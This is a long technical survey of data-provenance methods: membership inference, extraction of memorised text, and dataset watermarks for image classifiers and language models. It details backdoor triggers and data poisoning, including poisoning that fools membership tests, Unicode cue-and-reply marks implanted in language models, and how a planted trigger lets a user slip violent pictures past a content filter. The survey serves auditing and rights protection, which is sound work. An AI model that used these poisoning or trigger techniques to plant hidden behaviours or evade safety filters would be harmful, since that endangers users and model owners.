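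Querying a model about every pair can be expensive, so Huang and colleagues let the owner test pairs in random order and stop early. Normally, an owner who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will make too many false accusations. Their method instead maintains a confidence interval for the final count that allows for repeated checking. The owner chooses the highest acceptable false-detection rate in advance, 5% in the experiments. Half of that covers the chance that the interval is ever wrong, and the other half covers the chance that an innocent model reaches the threshold by luck. With 1,000 pairs, their formula sets the threshold at 562 wins, so 550 would not be enough. (The formula is cautious, since an exact calculation would put the threshold at about 532.)

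They ran each experiment 20 times, with the owner's items making up a tenth of the training or fine-tuning data:

| Model | Use detected (of 20) | False detections (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, three datasets | 20, 20, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Image encoders trained without labels, three datasets | 19, 20, 20 | not reported |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned for one pass on three text datasets | 20, 20, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |
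| CLIP, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned for one pass | 20 | 0 |

When the owner's share of the classifiers' training data fell to 1% and the owner could see only the predicted label, detection stayed at 20 of 20 on two datasets but dropped to 8 of 20 on the third. With Llama 2, the test needed around 300 to 400 pairs on average after one pass over the data, and about 12 after three passes.

These results offer the archive limited encouragement. A publisher might well supply a tenth of a small fine-tuning set, but even 40,000 articles are a tiny part of the data for a large model's initial training. Huang and colleagues expect the method to carry over because large models memorise their data, but they lacked the resources to test this. The passive signals are faint after a single pass, so the archive should expect to miss much of the real use of its articles. The protection against false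 accusations, however, does not depend on the archive's share of the data.

An owner who writes the "secret" versions after seeing the model's scores can make the published ones win. To convince a judge that this didn't happen, Huang and colleagues have the owner deposit a cryptographic commitment to both versions before publication, which fixes their content without revealing it. A dishonest owner who could choose the random order of the test could also try different orders until the result was positive, so Huang and colleagues propose deriving the order from the commitments. The commitments don't show that a fair coin chose which version to publish, so a sceptical judge would want evidence of that too.

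### When a model reproduces a long passage

Extraction means getting a model to output its training data word for word, or nearly so. It needs no preparation, so it can work for articles that crawlers copied years ago. Zhang and colleagues treat it as another ranking test, in which the real text has to come first among all plausible continuations of a prompt. If the owner tries |P| prompts, and each has |U| roughly equally likely continuations, then:

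false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

If each token had two equally likely options, a 50-token passage would have about 10¹⁵ possible versions, and an owner who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in 10¹² of a false match. A passage of five words, or about seven tokens, would have only 128 versions. The assumption of equal likelihood is crude, and it fails badly for some prompts. Almost any model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", and a model told to repeat a sentence will usually repeat it.

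Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorization, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper wrote the note because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counts every run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each short excerpt. The prompts were detailed plot summaries of those excerpts, so a model could match the book partly by rearranging words from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 results, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

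Cooper thinks the paper should also have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, where any coverage would be a false positive. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

Even a genuine match does not show which copy of a text the trainer used. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could complete exactly from the first. They deleted those sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, but it still completed about 40% of them. For each of the handful they looked up, the original data contained a near-copy that exact matching had missed. When they deleted everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, about 1% of the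 completions remained, and a larger share of those were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The completions were only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum, but a longer article can have near-copies too. If a model reproduces one of the archive's articles, the company trained on that text in some form, possibly from another site.

Models never reproduce most of their training data, which is the main limit of extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books, though Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few in full, including the first Harry Potter book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered almost all of two in-copyright books from one commercial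 model, but 10% or less of the book in most experiments. An ordinary news article, unlike a famous book, is not widely copied and quoted online, so a failed attempt to extract it is very weak evidence that the company left it out of the training data.

### What passive tests can still contribute

Passive tests remain useful where a false alarm has minor consequences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of using one as a filter before a more demanding check. The archive could score all 40,000 articles, then try to extract only the 500 most suspicious. A false lead would waste some queries but harm nobody.

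An accusation can also draw on evidence other than the test. Suppose server logs show that the company's crawler downloaded the archive's articles, and on that evidence the probability that the company trained on them is 50%. A positive result from a test with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5% multiplies the odds of training by eight, which raises the probability to 89%. This is a fair defence of passive tests, but it depends on the 5% being accurate. If the actual false positive rate for these articles is 30%, the same result raises the probability only to 57%, and the archive has no reliable way to tell which rate applies.

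Statisticians can narrow that uncertainty. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats the comparison of members and non-members as an observational study, like a comparison of patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not. Its method trains a classifier to estimate from the text alone how likely each text is to be a member, then gives more weight to the non-members that look most like members. A non-member with an estimated probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with 0.2 gets 0.25.

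They tried this correction on a small model they had fine-tuned on the titles of White House press statements from the Biden years. With titles from Donald Trump's second term as the non-members, a simple loss test had an AUC above 0.95. The correction lowered it to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden-era titles as the non-members. The method requires that every kind of member text could also have appeared among the non-members, and that the classifier detects the differences that matter. It estimates average effects over a population of texts, so it can't show much about a single article. It also wouldn't remove the Harry Potter problem, because the correction's weights depend on the text and not on what other people wrote about it.

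Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer an add-on for existing tests that they say guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. In the earlier example of 4 correct accusations and 50 wrong ones, that share was 93%. Such a guarantee would help owners a great deal, but if it relies on known non-members, the same objection applies as to the p-values above.

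A company could also challenge a positive test by running it on similar records it never used. Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an investigator and a company having this dispute before a judge in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, and they found that such tests often flag the similar records too. A positive result may then show that the model memorised a group of similar records without showing which of them the company had.

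Negative results are also unreliable if someone has tampered with the training data. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned training sets so that membership tests gave the wrong answer for chosen texts, and pushed the performance of existing tests well below random guessing. They also derived a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its robustness to this poisoning, so a more accurate test may be easier to fool.

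## Marks in images

Most research on marking images concerns classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The archive might also publish photographs labelled football, flood, election and so on, and want to know whether anyone trains a classifier on them. An ordinary invisible watermark would help it recognise copies of its files but leave no usable trace in a classifier. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) explains that training ignores a pattern that doesn't help to predict the label, so the archive has to tie its mark to the labels.

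### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles and colleagues named their mark after the radioactive tracers that doctors use. It relies on the way a classifier reaches its answer. The first part of the network, the feature extractor, turns a photograph x into a list of d numbers, φ(x), called its features. The last layer holds a list of d weights for each class. It multiplies the features by each class's weights, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. One can picture the features of a photograph and the weights of a class as two arrows in a space with d dimensions. The owner tilts the features, and training then tilts the weights:

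1. The owner takes a classifier that is already trained, the marking network, and draws a random direction u for each class.
2. The owner adjusts the pixels of some photographs so that their features lean towards the direction for their class. For each photograph, a program looks for the altered version x̃ that minimises −(φ(x̃) − φ(x))·u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖. The first term rewards movement along u, and the other two penalise changes to the pixels and to the features. There is also a fixed limit on how much any pixel can change.
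3. The owner publishes the altered photographs with their correct labels.
4. Someone trains a classifier on them. Each football photograph pulls the football weights towards its own features, so the marked ones also pull those weights towards u.
5. The owner measures the cosine of the angle between u and the weights w for each class. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

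Because the owner drew u at random, w is unrelated to u if the trainer never used the marked photographs. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.044 for 512 features. A cosine of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, and chance would produce one that high only two or three times in a million. As with a randomly drawn code in a web page, the owner can calculate this probability without knowing how an innocent company trains its models.

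The cosine for a single class may be unremarkable, so the owner computes a p-value for each class and combines them by Fisher's method:

Z = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ

If only chance is at work, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per class, which gives the combined p-value. Three classes with p = 0.1 each combine to p ≈ 0.03, and ten such classes to p ≈ 0.0008.

If the trainer builds a feature extractor from scratch, the 17th number in its list of features may not measure the same thing as the 17th in the marking network's list, so comparing w with u directly would be meaningless. The owner therefore runs unmarked photographs through both networks and fits a linear map from one list of features to the other. The owner then uses this map to convert the suspect classifier's weights to the marking network's feature space before measuring the cosine. The null distribution stays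 the same because u is still random and independent of both networks and the map.

Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. They marked 1% of it, or about 13 pictures per class, with changes too faint to see. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, from scratch and detected the mark with p below 0.0001. The marks did not noticeably change the classifier's accuracy. The same marked pictures gave even lower p-values with two other network designs and a higher one, about 0.007, with a third, VGG-16. Two public models trained on unmarked data had p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, consistent with chance.

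### Where radioactive marks are weak

A thousand classes give Fisher's method a thousand p-values to combine, and many owners have far fewer. Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, repeated the test on smaller datasets and marked a much larger share of the pictures:

| Dataset | p-value with 10% marked | p-value with 20% marked |
|---|---|---|
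| 10 classes, 500 pictures each | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 30 classes, 500 pictures each | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 50 classes, 500 pictures each | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 100 classes, 500 pictures each | 0.00001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 classes, 5,000 pictures each | 0.002 | 0.01 |

With 500 pictures per class, the test failed for 10 and 30 classes. More pictures per class helped, but the p-values for 10 classes still gave only modest evidence. Tekgul and Asokan got better results by fitting the map between the two networks on the marked pictures instead of unmarked ones. With 30 classes and 10% of pictures marked, this lowered p to 0.0006, though the test still failed on the smallest dataset. However, the marked pictures depend on u, so a map fitted on them is no longer independent of u. In their experiments, classifiers trained without marked pictures still had p-values above 0.1, but this is no longer mathematically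 guaranteed.

The marking network also has to suit the pictures. When Sablayrolles and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet to mark photographs of places, they had to mark 10% of the collection to reach a p-value of 0.0005.

The cosine test also needs the classifier's weights, which most companies don't release. If a service returns probabilities, the owner can instead compare the model's loss on the marked pictures with its loss on the originals. A lower loss on the marked versions suggests that the model was trained on them, but this test gives no p-value. On ImageNet, it worked only when at least 20% of the training data was marked. Tekgul and Asokan found that it worked on all their small datasets, even where the cosine test failed. They also point out that the trainer has copies of the marked pictures, so it could recognise them in the owner's queries and return random answers.

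Alternatively, the owner can train a second classifier to imitate the suspect model's outputs, then run the cosine test on that classifier. With 2% of ImageNet marked, this gave a p-value of about 0.0009, but it required a very large number of queries.

### Backdoor watermarks

A backdoor watermark gives the model a behaviour that the owner can check through ordinary queries. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed the idea, and *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) developed it for images, text and graphs. The marking follows the BadNets attack. The archive adds a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner, to a small share of its photographs and changes their labels to a target label, such as "football". A classifier trained on the collection learns to label photographs with the square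 as "football".

To test a suspect model, the archive takes photographs from other classes and submits each one with and without the square. For each pair, it records the probability the model assigns to "football" without the square, P_b, and with it, P_w. The null hypothesis is P_w = P_b + τ and the alternative is P_w > P_b + τ, where τ is a margin the archive chooses in advance. A paired t-test, which compares each photograph with its altered copy, gives the p-value. If the probability of "football" on flood photographs rises from about 0.02 to about 0.9, a few dozen pairs are plenty. If the service returns only labels, the archive checks how often adding the square changes a photograph's label to "football".

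Changing the labels makes a mark easy to learn but also easy to notice, since anyone who looks at the data will see photographs of floods labelled as football. Later marks often keep the correct labels. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) tested such a mark on text, images and audio, and *X-Mark* (2026) uses one for medical images. Correct labels make the mark harder to learn, because a classifier can recognise a football photograph from the pitch and the players without using the trigger.

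In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) compared marks with changed and unchanged labels. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on 50 classes from ImageNet. When 10% of the pictures had a visible patch and changed labels, the classifiers assigned every triggered picture to the target class on both datasets. With a mark that left labels unchanged, they did so for 96% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 but only 30% on ImageNet, where the mark could alter at most 2% of the data. With a second mark that left labels unchanged, applied to 10% of the pictures, the figures were 71% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Both of these marks also lowered the classifiers' ordinary accuracy more than the visible patch did.

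The t-test's p-value can be misleading. It accounts for chance in the selection of query photographs, but not for the possibility that a classifier that wasn't trained on the owner's data happens to react to the trigger. If a classifier processes a white square a little like a goal, adding the square will raise its probability of "football" on almost any photograph. More queries will then lower the p-value and make the false accusation look stronger, just as more articles make a difference in style between published texts and drafts more statistically significant.

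The margin τ is meant to absorb such reactions. But Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, object that nobody has proved that models not trained on the data stay within this margin, and that the margin's value has no theoretical or experimental support. Sablayrolles and colleagues had a related problem with a backdoor that left labels unchanged and used a pattern of random noise as the trigger. The classifier became more confident on about 90% of the pictures with the trigger, but other random noise had the same effect. A positive result therefore couldn't show that the model had been trained on their pattern. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) investigates the possibility of counterfeit triggers.

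### Can a mark avoid planting a fault?

Yuan and colleagues raise the more practical objection that an attacker can exploit a backdoor planted as a mark. If a website uses the classifier to block violent pictures, a user who knows about the white square can add it to a violent picture, and the classifier will label it "football". The fault also affects customers who licensed the photographs.

Li, Bai and colleagues respond with an untargeted mark, which makes the classifier unreliable on photographs containing the trigger without steering it to a particular answer. In the simpler version, the owner adds the trigger to some photographs and gives each a random label. The other version keeps the correct labels and uses optimisation to find pixel changes that make the classifier's answers vary widely. In both cases, the owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label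 by more than a threshold τ, which was 0.25 in the experiments. The owner therefore needs access to the suspect classifier's probabilities. The test uses only photographs that the suspect classifies correctly without the trigger. A poor classifier often already gives the correct label a low probability, which leaves little room for a drop and could cause the test to miss a model that was trained on the data.

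With 10% of the data marked, the version with random labels gave p-values of 10⁻³⁶ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻¹⁰ on ImageNet. The version with correct labels gave 10⁻¹⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on ImageNet. Unmarked classifiers had p-values close to 1, though the doubts about the t-test apply here too.

The untargeted mark can still do harm, although Li and colleagues call it harmless. A user who wants to get a violent picture past a classifier can no longer choose a label such as "football", but any non-violent label will do, and the trigger still caused errors on 74% to 92% of pictures. The version with correct labels also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 92.5% to 87%.

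Data taggants, the method of Bouaziz and colleagues, avoid this security risk more convincingly. The owner generates secret keys, each a picture of pure random noise paired with a randomly drawn label. A classifier trained on the data should give each noise picture its paired label and behave normally on real photographs. Nobody would submit those noise pictures in ordinary use, so an attacker has little to exploit.

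The keys never appear in the published data. If a key pairs a noise picture with the label "flood", the owner takes some real flood photographs and slightly alters their pixels, keeping the correct labels. The owner chooses the alterations so that training on these photographs changes a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the key would.

The test needs only the model's top k labels for each key. With C possible classes, an innocent model has a chance of k/C of including the randomly drawn label, whatever it makes of the noise. The number of hits among K keys therefore follows a binomial distribution:

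p-value = Pr[Binomial(K, k/C) ≥ observed hits]

On ImageNet, with C = 1,000 and k = 10, each key has a 1% chance of a hit. One hit among ten keys gives a p-value of about 0.1, and five hits give about 0.00000002. Here the p-value does cover the risk that a model that was not trained on the data reacts to the key, because it is calculated from the random draw of the labels.

Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 pictures, and trained four classifiers on the result. On average, the classifiers ranked 87.5% of the key labels among their top ten answers, with no clear loss of accuracy. They report a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the four models. An owner usually has only one suspect model, and nine hits out of ten keys would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. That is slightly too low, because the researchers drew 20 keys and kept the ten that looked easiest to implant,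 which could favour labels that models tend to give to noise anyway. If all 20 keys counted, nine hits would still give a p-value of about 10⁻¹³.

When the service returned only its top label, one key in ten succeeded, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 for one model. Detection also depended on how well the owner had guessed the trainer's methods. When the two sides cropped and recoloured their training pictures differently, the share of top-ten hits fell from 87.5% to 32.5%. When the owner also prepared the mark with a different family of network from the trainer's, the share was often around 10%, too low to support an accusation. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test cases where the trainer mixes the marked collection with other data, as a company that took the archive's photographs probably would.

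Zhu, Han and Yang (2025), in *HoneyImage*, plant no special response at all. Their method strengthens the ordinary signal from membership inference, the lower loss on data that the model trained on:

1. The owner splits the collection in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses it to score the pictures in the other half.
2. The owner selects the pictures with the highest loss, which are the hardest to classify without having trained on them.
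3. A program slightly alters these pictures to widen the gap in loss between models trained with them and models trained without them. The labels stay correct.
4. To test a suspect, the owner compares its loss on each altered picture with the loss of a classifier that the owner trained without those pictures. A large gap counts as evidence of use.

To run the test, the owner needs probabilities from the suspect model and a classifier of their own. In the experiments, about 1% of the pictures in each dataset were altered. The AUC was 0.89 on photographs of skin lesions, 0.91 on abdominal scans and 0.97 on satellite images. On the skin-lesion photographs, it rose to between 0.96 and 0.97 when the suspect models used different network designs from the owner's. A user gains little from knowing about this mark, because the classifiers still labelled 95% to 99% of the altered medical pictures correctly.

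However, HoneyImage, like other membership inference tests, gives the owner no way to limit the risk of a false accusation. On the skin-lesion photographs, the test correctly flagged 81% of the altered pictures when the suspect model had trained on them, but also flagged 13% when it had not. The owner can't compute a valid p-value by counting the flags among 100 pictures, because one unusual classifier may raise false flags on many of them at once. The method also has no random choice that could be used to limit the risk, but an owner could add one by using the two-version method of Huang, Gong and Reiter.

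*Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (NDSS security conference, 2026), returns to triggers but links each one to a pattern of answers. The scheme is for people who supply data to a broker, which may sell it without paying them. Its two versions differ greatly in how well they meet the objection about harm.

The first version works on services that return only labels. The contributor picks, for example, two target labels, adds the trigger to some pictures, and gives 20% of them the first label and 80% the second. The test checks whether a suspect model gives triggered pictures these two labels, and whether it does so in roughly those proportions. The second check can detect a weakly learned mark that the first misses. But Wang and colleagues accept the smaller of the two p-values, which could nearly double the false positive rate at a threshold of 5%. This caused no false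 positives in their experiments, since unmarked models had p-values close to 1.

They describe the scheme as non-harmful, meaning that it reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary data only slightly (by less than 0.6 percentage points on average for each trigger). The first version is still unsafe, because a user who knows the trigger can make the model give most violent pictures the second label, almost as reliably as with an ordinary backdoor.

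The second version raises the probability of a target label to second place without changing the model's top answer. For each triggered picture with the target label, the contributor adds three copies with the correct label, so the model learns to give the target label a probability of about 1/4. The owner tests for this rise with a paired t-test, which requires access to the model's probabilities. This version answers the objection better, since the trigger shouldn't change the label that the classifier reports. However, a curator who looks for duplicates could notice the copies.

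Wang and colleagues marked 1% of the data and used 100 triggered pictures per test. On three image datasets, the trigger produced the intended behaviour in 88% of cases on average for the first version and 95% for the second. The first version failed on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a subtle warping that differed from picture to picture, with a success rate of 22% and a p-value of 0.27, but the second version still worked. The first version detected its mark when only 0.4% of the pictures carried it. Both versions also worked on text.

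### Models trained without labels

All these marks depend on labels, but many image models now learn from unlabelled pictures. In contrastive learning, a model is given two altered copies of the same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured differently, and learns to give them similar features. In many versions it also learns to give different pictures different features. This training doesn't use the archive's label "football", so the model can't learn to link a mark to that label.

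Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, looked for marks that would work on such models. They tried six published poisoning attacks and found many unreliable, because the trigger often failed to produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. But the trigger did make the features of triggered pictures bunch together, whatever the pictures showed. An owner can test for that bunching even when the attack fails, and Dai and colleagues turned four of the six attacks into usable marks this way. They designed tests for three levels of access: the features, the probabilities from a classifier built on top of the model, and that classifier's labels alone.

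A photo archive may worry more about image generators than about classifiers. *BitMark* (2025) cites findings that watermarks in pictures made by diffusion models do not carry over to other models trained on those pictures. One explanation is that the new model compresses each picture and adds noise to it during training, which can destroy a faint pattern. BitMark's own watermark does carry over to models fine-tuned on the marked pictures, but a generator has to add it while producing a picture, so the archive cannot use it on its existing photographs.

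## Marks in text for language models

Language models learn to predict the next token from the text alone, so an owner doesn't have to tie a mark to a label. If the archive adds something to its articles that nobody could predict from other sources, a model trained on them can learn it. But a mark that appears only once in the training data has almost no detectable effect on the model, so owners repeat it or spread a fainter one over many documents. Both methods require owners to change what they publish.

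### Random strings and lookalike letters

The nine-digit identifier described earlier is about the simplest mark. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied how long such a string should be and how many documents should contain it. The owner adds the string to the end of every document in a collection and later compares the model's average loss on it with the loss on many fresh strings, as in the ranking test.

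Repeating the string lowers the model's loss on it, but the loss can't fall below zero, so further repetition eventually stops helping. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents added little. A longer string also helps because an average over more characters varies less from one fresh string to the next. Suppose the loss on a single character has a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.22 over 20 characters and 0.11 over 80. If training lowers the published string's average loss by 0.5, that loss ends up 2.2 standard deviations below the mean for the other strings at 20 characters and 4.5 at 80.

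Wei and colleagues' second mark replaces letters with lookalikes that have different Unicode character codes, such as the Cyrillic "a" for the Latin "a". They listed 28 such swaps. In the stronger version, the owner randomly chooses which letters to swap in each word, then spells the word that way throughout the collection. Readers see no difference, but the software that divides text into tokens breaks the altered words into rare fragments. The test compares the model's loss on the marked text with its loss on the same text under other random spellings. This mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. It weakened when several owners used the method at once, because each word has only a few possible spellings and the model had soon seen most of them.

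Wei and colleagues tested random strings on a large model by looking for some that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Posts on programming forums often contain hashes, which are fixed-length codes that software computes from a file and that look random. The team compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same format. They estimate that detection is reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a false positive rate of 5%.

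That figure is a rough guide. Some hashes of 128 characters were more than ten standard deviations from the mean after only 12 occurrences, while hashes of 32 characters gave a strong signal only after more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak signals despite many occurrences, because the repeats were in the same document. The archive could easily put one string on several hundred articles, but a novelist with three books would find it harder to repeat a string across enough documents.

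### Traps that read like text

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same with books. They had a language model write nonsense passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, then inserted each passage into one book, at between one and 1,000 random places. A partner team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, including two passes over these books. Passive tests on unmarked books in the training data were close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The best test for the traps divided the model's loss by that of a reference model, and its AUC depended on the length of the trap and the number of copies:

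| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best of these results is modest, and it required a lot of added text. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, about the average length of the books. Traps that were harder to predict worked better. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

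The hashes in BLOOM needed far fewer copies than the traps. This may be partly because BLOOM has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model used to test the traps, but an owner can control two other differences. A hash is a string of random characters rather than a passage of text, and it can occur in many separate documents, whereas each trap was confined to one book. The archive would probably do better to put a long random string in many articles than to repeat a sentence many times in one article.

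Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in an invisible element in a web page's code, as suggested earlier for canaries, and Apache Nutch, the crawler software that Common Crawl uses, collected it. A trainer who removes repeated passages from the data may still remove exact copies of a trap. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore examines "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another.

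All these tests need token probabilities. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) avoids that need by inserting invented facts in ordinary prose. Once the trainer has taught the model to answer questions, the owner can ask about the invented subject and check the reply for those facts. This could suit a publisher of fiction or puzzles, but a news archive would have to publish claims it knows are false.

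### Invisible cues and replies

Li, Ghozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, also need only the model's answers, and they leave every visible word as it was. Their mark consists of four Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen. A sequence of 20 of these characters forms the cue, and another 12 form the reply. The owner proceeds as follows:

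1. A trusted third party supplies 100 candidate marks, each with its own cue and reply. The owner picks one at random and keeps the other 99 secret.
2. The owner divides each document into sections and scatters the cue between the words of the odd sections and the reply between the words of the even ones. The last part of the cue also appears in the even sections, to link the two.
3. To test a model, the owner submits an odd section, followed by the opening words of the next section with the rest of the cue, and searches the output for the 12 characters of the reply.
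4. The owner repeats this with the same documents under each of the 99 unused marks and ranks all 100 by the number of replies.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 blog posts or poems, of which 50 carried the mark. Llama 2 gave the reply to 94% of the prompts for blog posts and 81% of those for poems. Mistral gave it to 59% and 13%. When the team enlarged the set of blog posts to 15,000 but still marked only 50, Mistral's rate fell to 45%. In more than 18,000 attempts, none of the unused replies appeared.

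The reported chance of missing a 50-document collection is less than 0.1%, even for Mistral on poems. But the calculation assumes that each prompt succeeds or fails independently. If the model happened not to learn the mark during a training run, all 50 prompts would fail.

The guaranteed p-value also cannot be lower than 0.01, however clear the result looks, because there are only 100 candidates. The character arrangement used in the experiments allows about 1.86 million marks, enough for some 18,000 owners with 100 candidates each. Giving each owner 1,000 candidates would lower this minimum to 0.001, but there would be enough marks for fewer than 1,900 owners unless the marks were made longer.

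All of this concerns fine-tuning. The team expects a weaker signal if the marked documents are in a model's initial training data.

### Rewriting with a secret key

An owner who is willing to reword documents can do without any repeated string. The usual tool is a watermark that Kirchenbauer and several co-authors published in 2023 for recognising machine-written text. Before a language model writes each token, a formula combines the preceding tokens with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The program then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount δ:

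new score = old score + δ if the token is green, old score otherwise

Because the model turns scores into probabilities exponentially, adding δ = 3 to a green token's score makes it about 20 times as likely relative to a red one. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model would otherwise score all tokens equally, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 87%. In practice the effect is smaller, because often only one word fits. The text reads like ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens.

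Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use the watermark to produce versions of a document that differ in a random way. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time with a different key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. Once the suspect model is available, the owner computes its perplexity on every version (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). For document i, with m private versions, the difference is

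dᵢ = perplexity(public version) − average perplexity(m private versions)

These differences should average zero if the trainer didn't use the public versions, and tend to be negative if it did. After trimming extreme values, the owner runs a paired t-test, t = d̄ / (s/√n), where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of documents. With 600 documents, an average difference of only −0.13 standard deviations gives t ≈ −3.2 and p ≈ 0.0008.

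The private versions replace held-out data. The unaltered original would not work for this purpose, because models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, whether or not they have trained on it. A classifier that only counted words could usually tell originals from rewritten versions, but not versions with different keys from each other.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this on benchmarks, sets of questions that researchers use to compare models and that lose their value if a model has trained on them. They rewrote four benchmarks and mixed the public versions into 6.7 billion tokens of web text. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. They then continued the training of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on this mixture. The p-values were:

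| Benchmark | STAMP | Same test, rewriting without a watermark | Dataset inference with unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.000007 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

The watermark made the p-values about 18 to 210 times smaller, probably because it makes the versions differ more and each one a little harder to predict. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001, and using more than five private versions helped little. The signal weakened as the team added web text, though only slightly between 4 and 6 billion tokens. Even 6 billion tokens is a small fraction of what a commercial model trains on. The team also continued training an existing model instead of starting from scratch, so the marked text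 came late in training and its effect had less time to fade.

The method also detected 44 newsletter posts (p = 0.002) and 500 scientific abstracts (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²). On models that had not trained on the tested texts, the p-values in the main checks ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, consistent with chance. The t-test assumes that differences for separate documents are independent. Rastogi and colleagues chose the public version once for each benchmark, but the method also allows an owner to draw the public version separately for each document. An owner who expects a dispute could do this to make the independence assumption easier to defend.

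*LexiMark* (2025) changes less of the text. It replaces the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms, which strengthens the signal for membership tests. It reports results as AUCs, which were higher than those of the marks it was compared with.

### Looking for the green list in the model

A company that sells access to a chatbot may watermark its output just to recognise the text later. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that if a competitor trains a model on that output, the model inherits a trace of the watermark. The same trace would appear in a model trained on the archive's articles if the archive reworded them with a key before publishing them.

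Training on marked text makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens, but only after pairs of tokens it saw in that text. The formula in the experiments used the two preceding tokens to determine which tokens were green, so the green list after "the prime" is unrelated to the one after "a late". An ordinary watermark detector run on whatever the model writes will therefore find very little.

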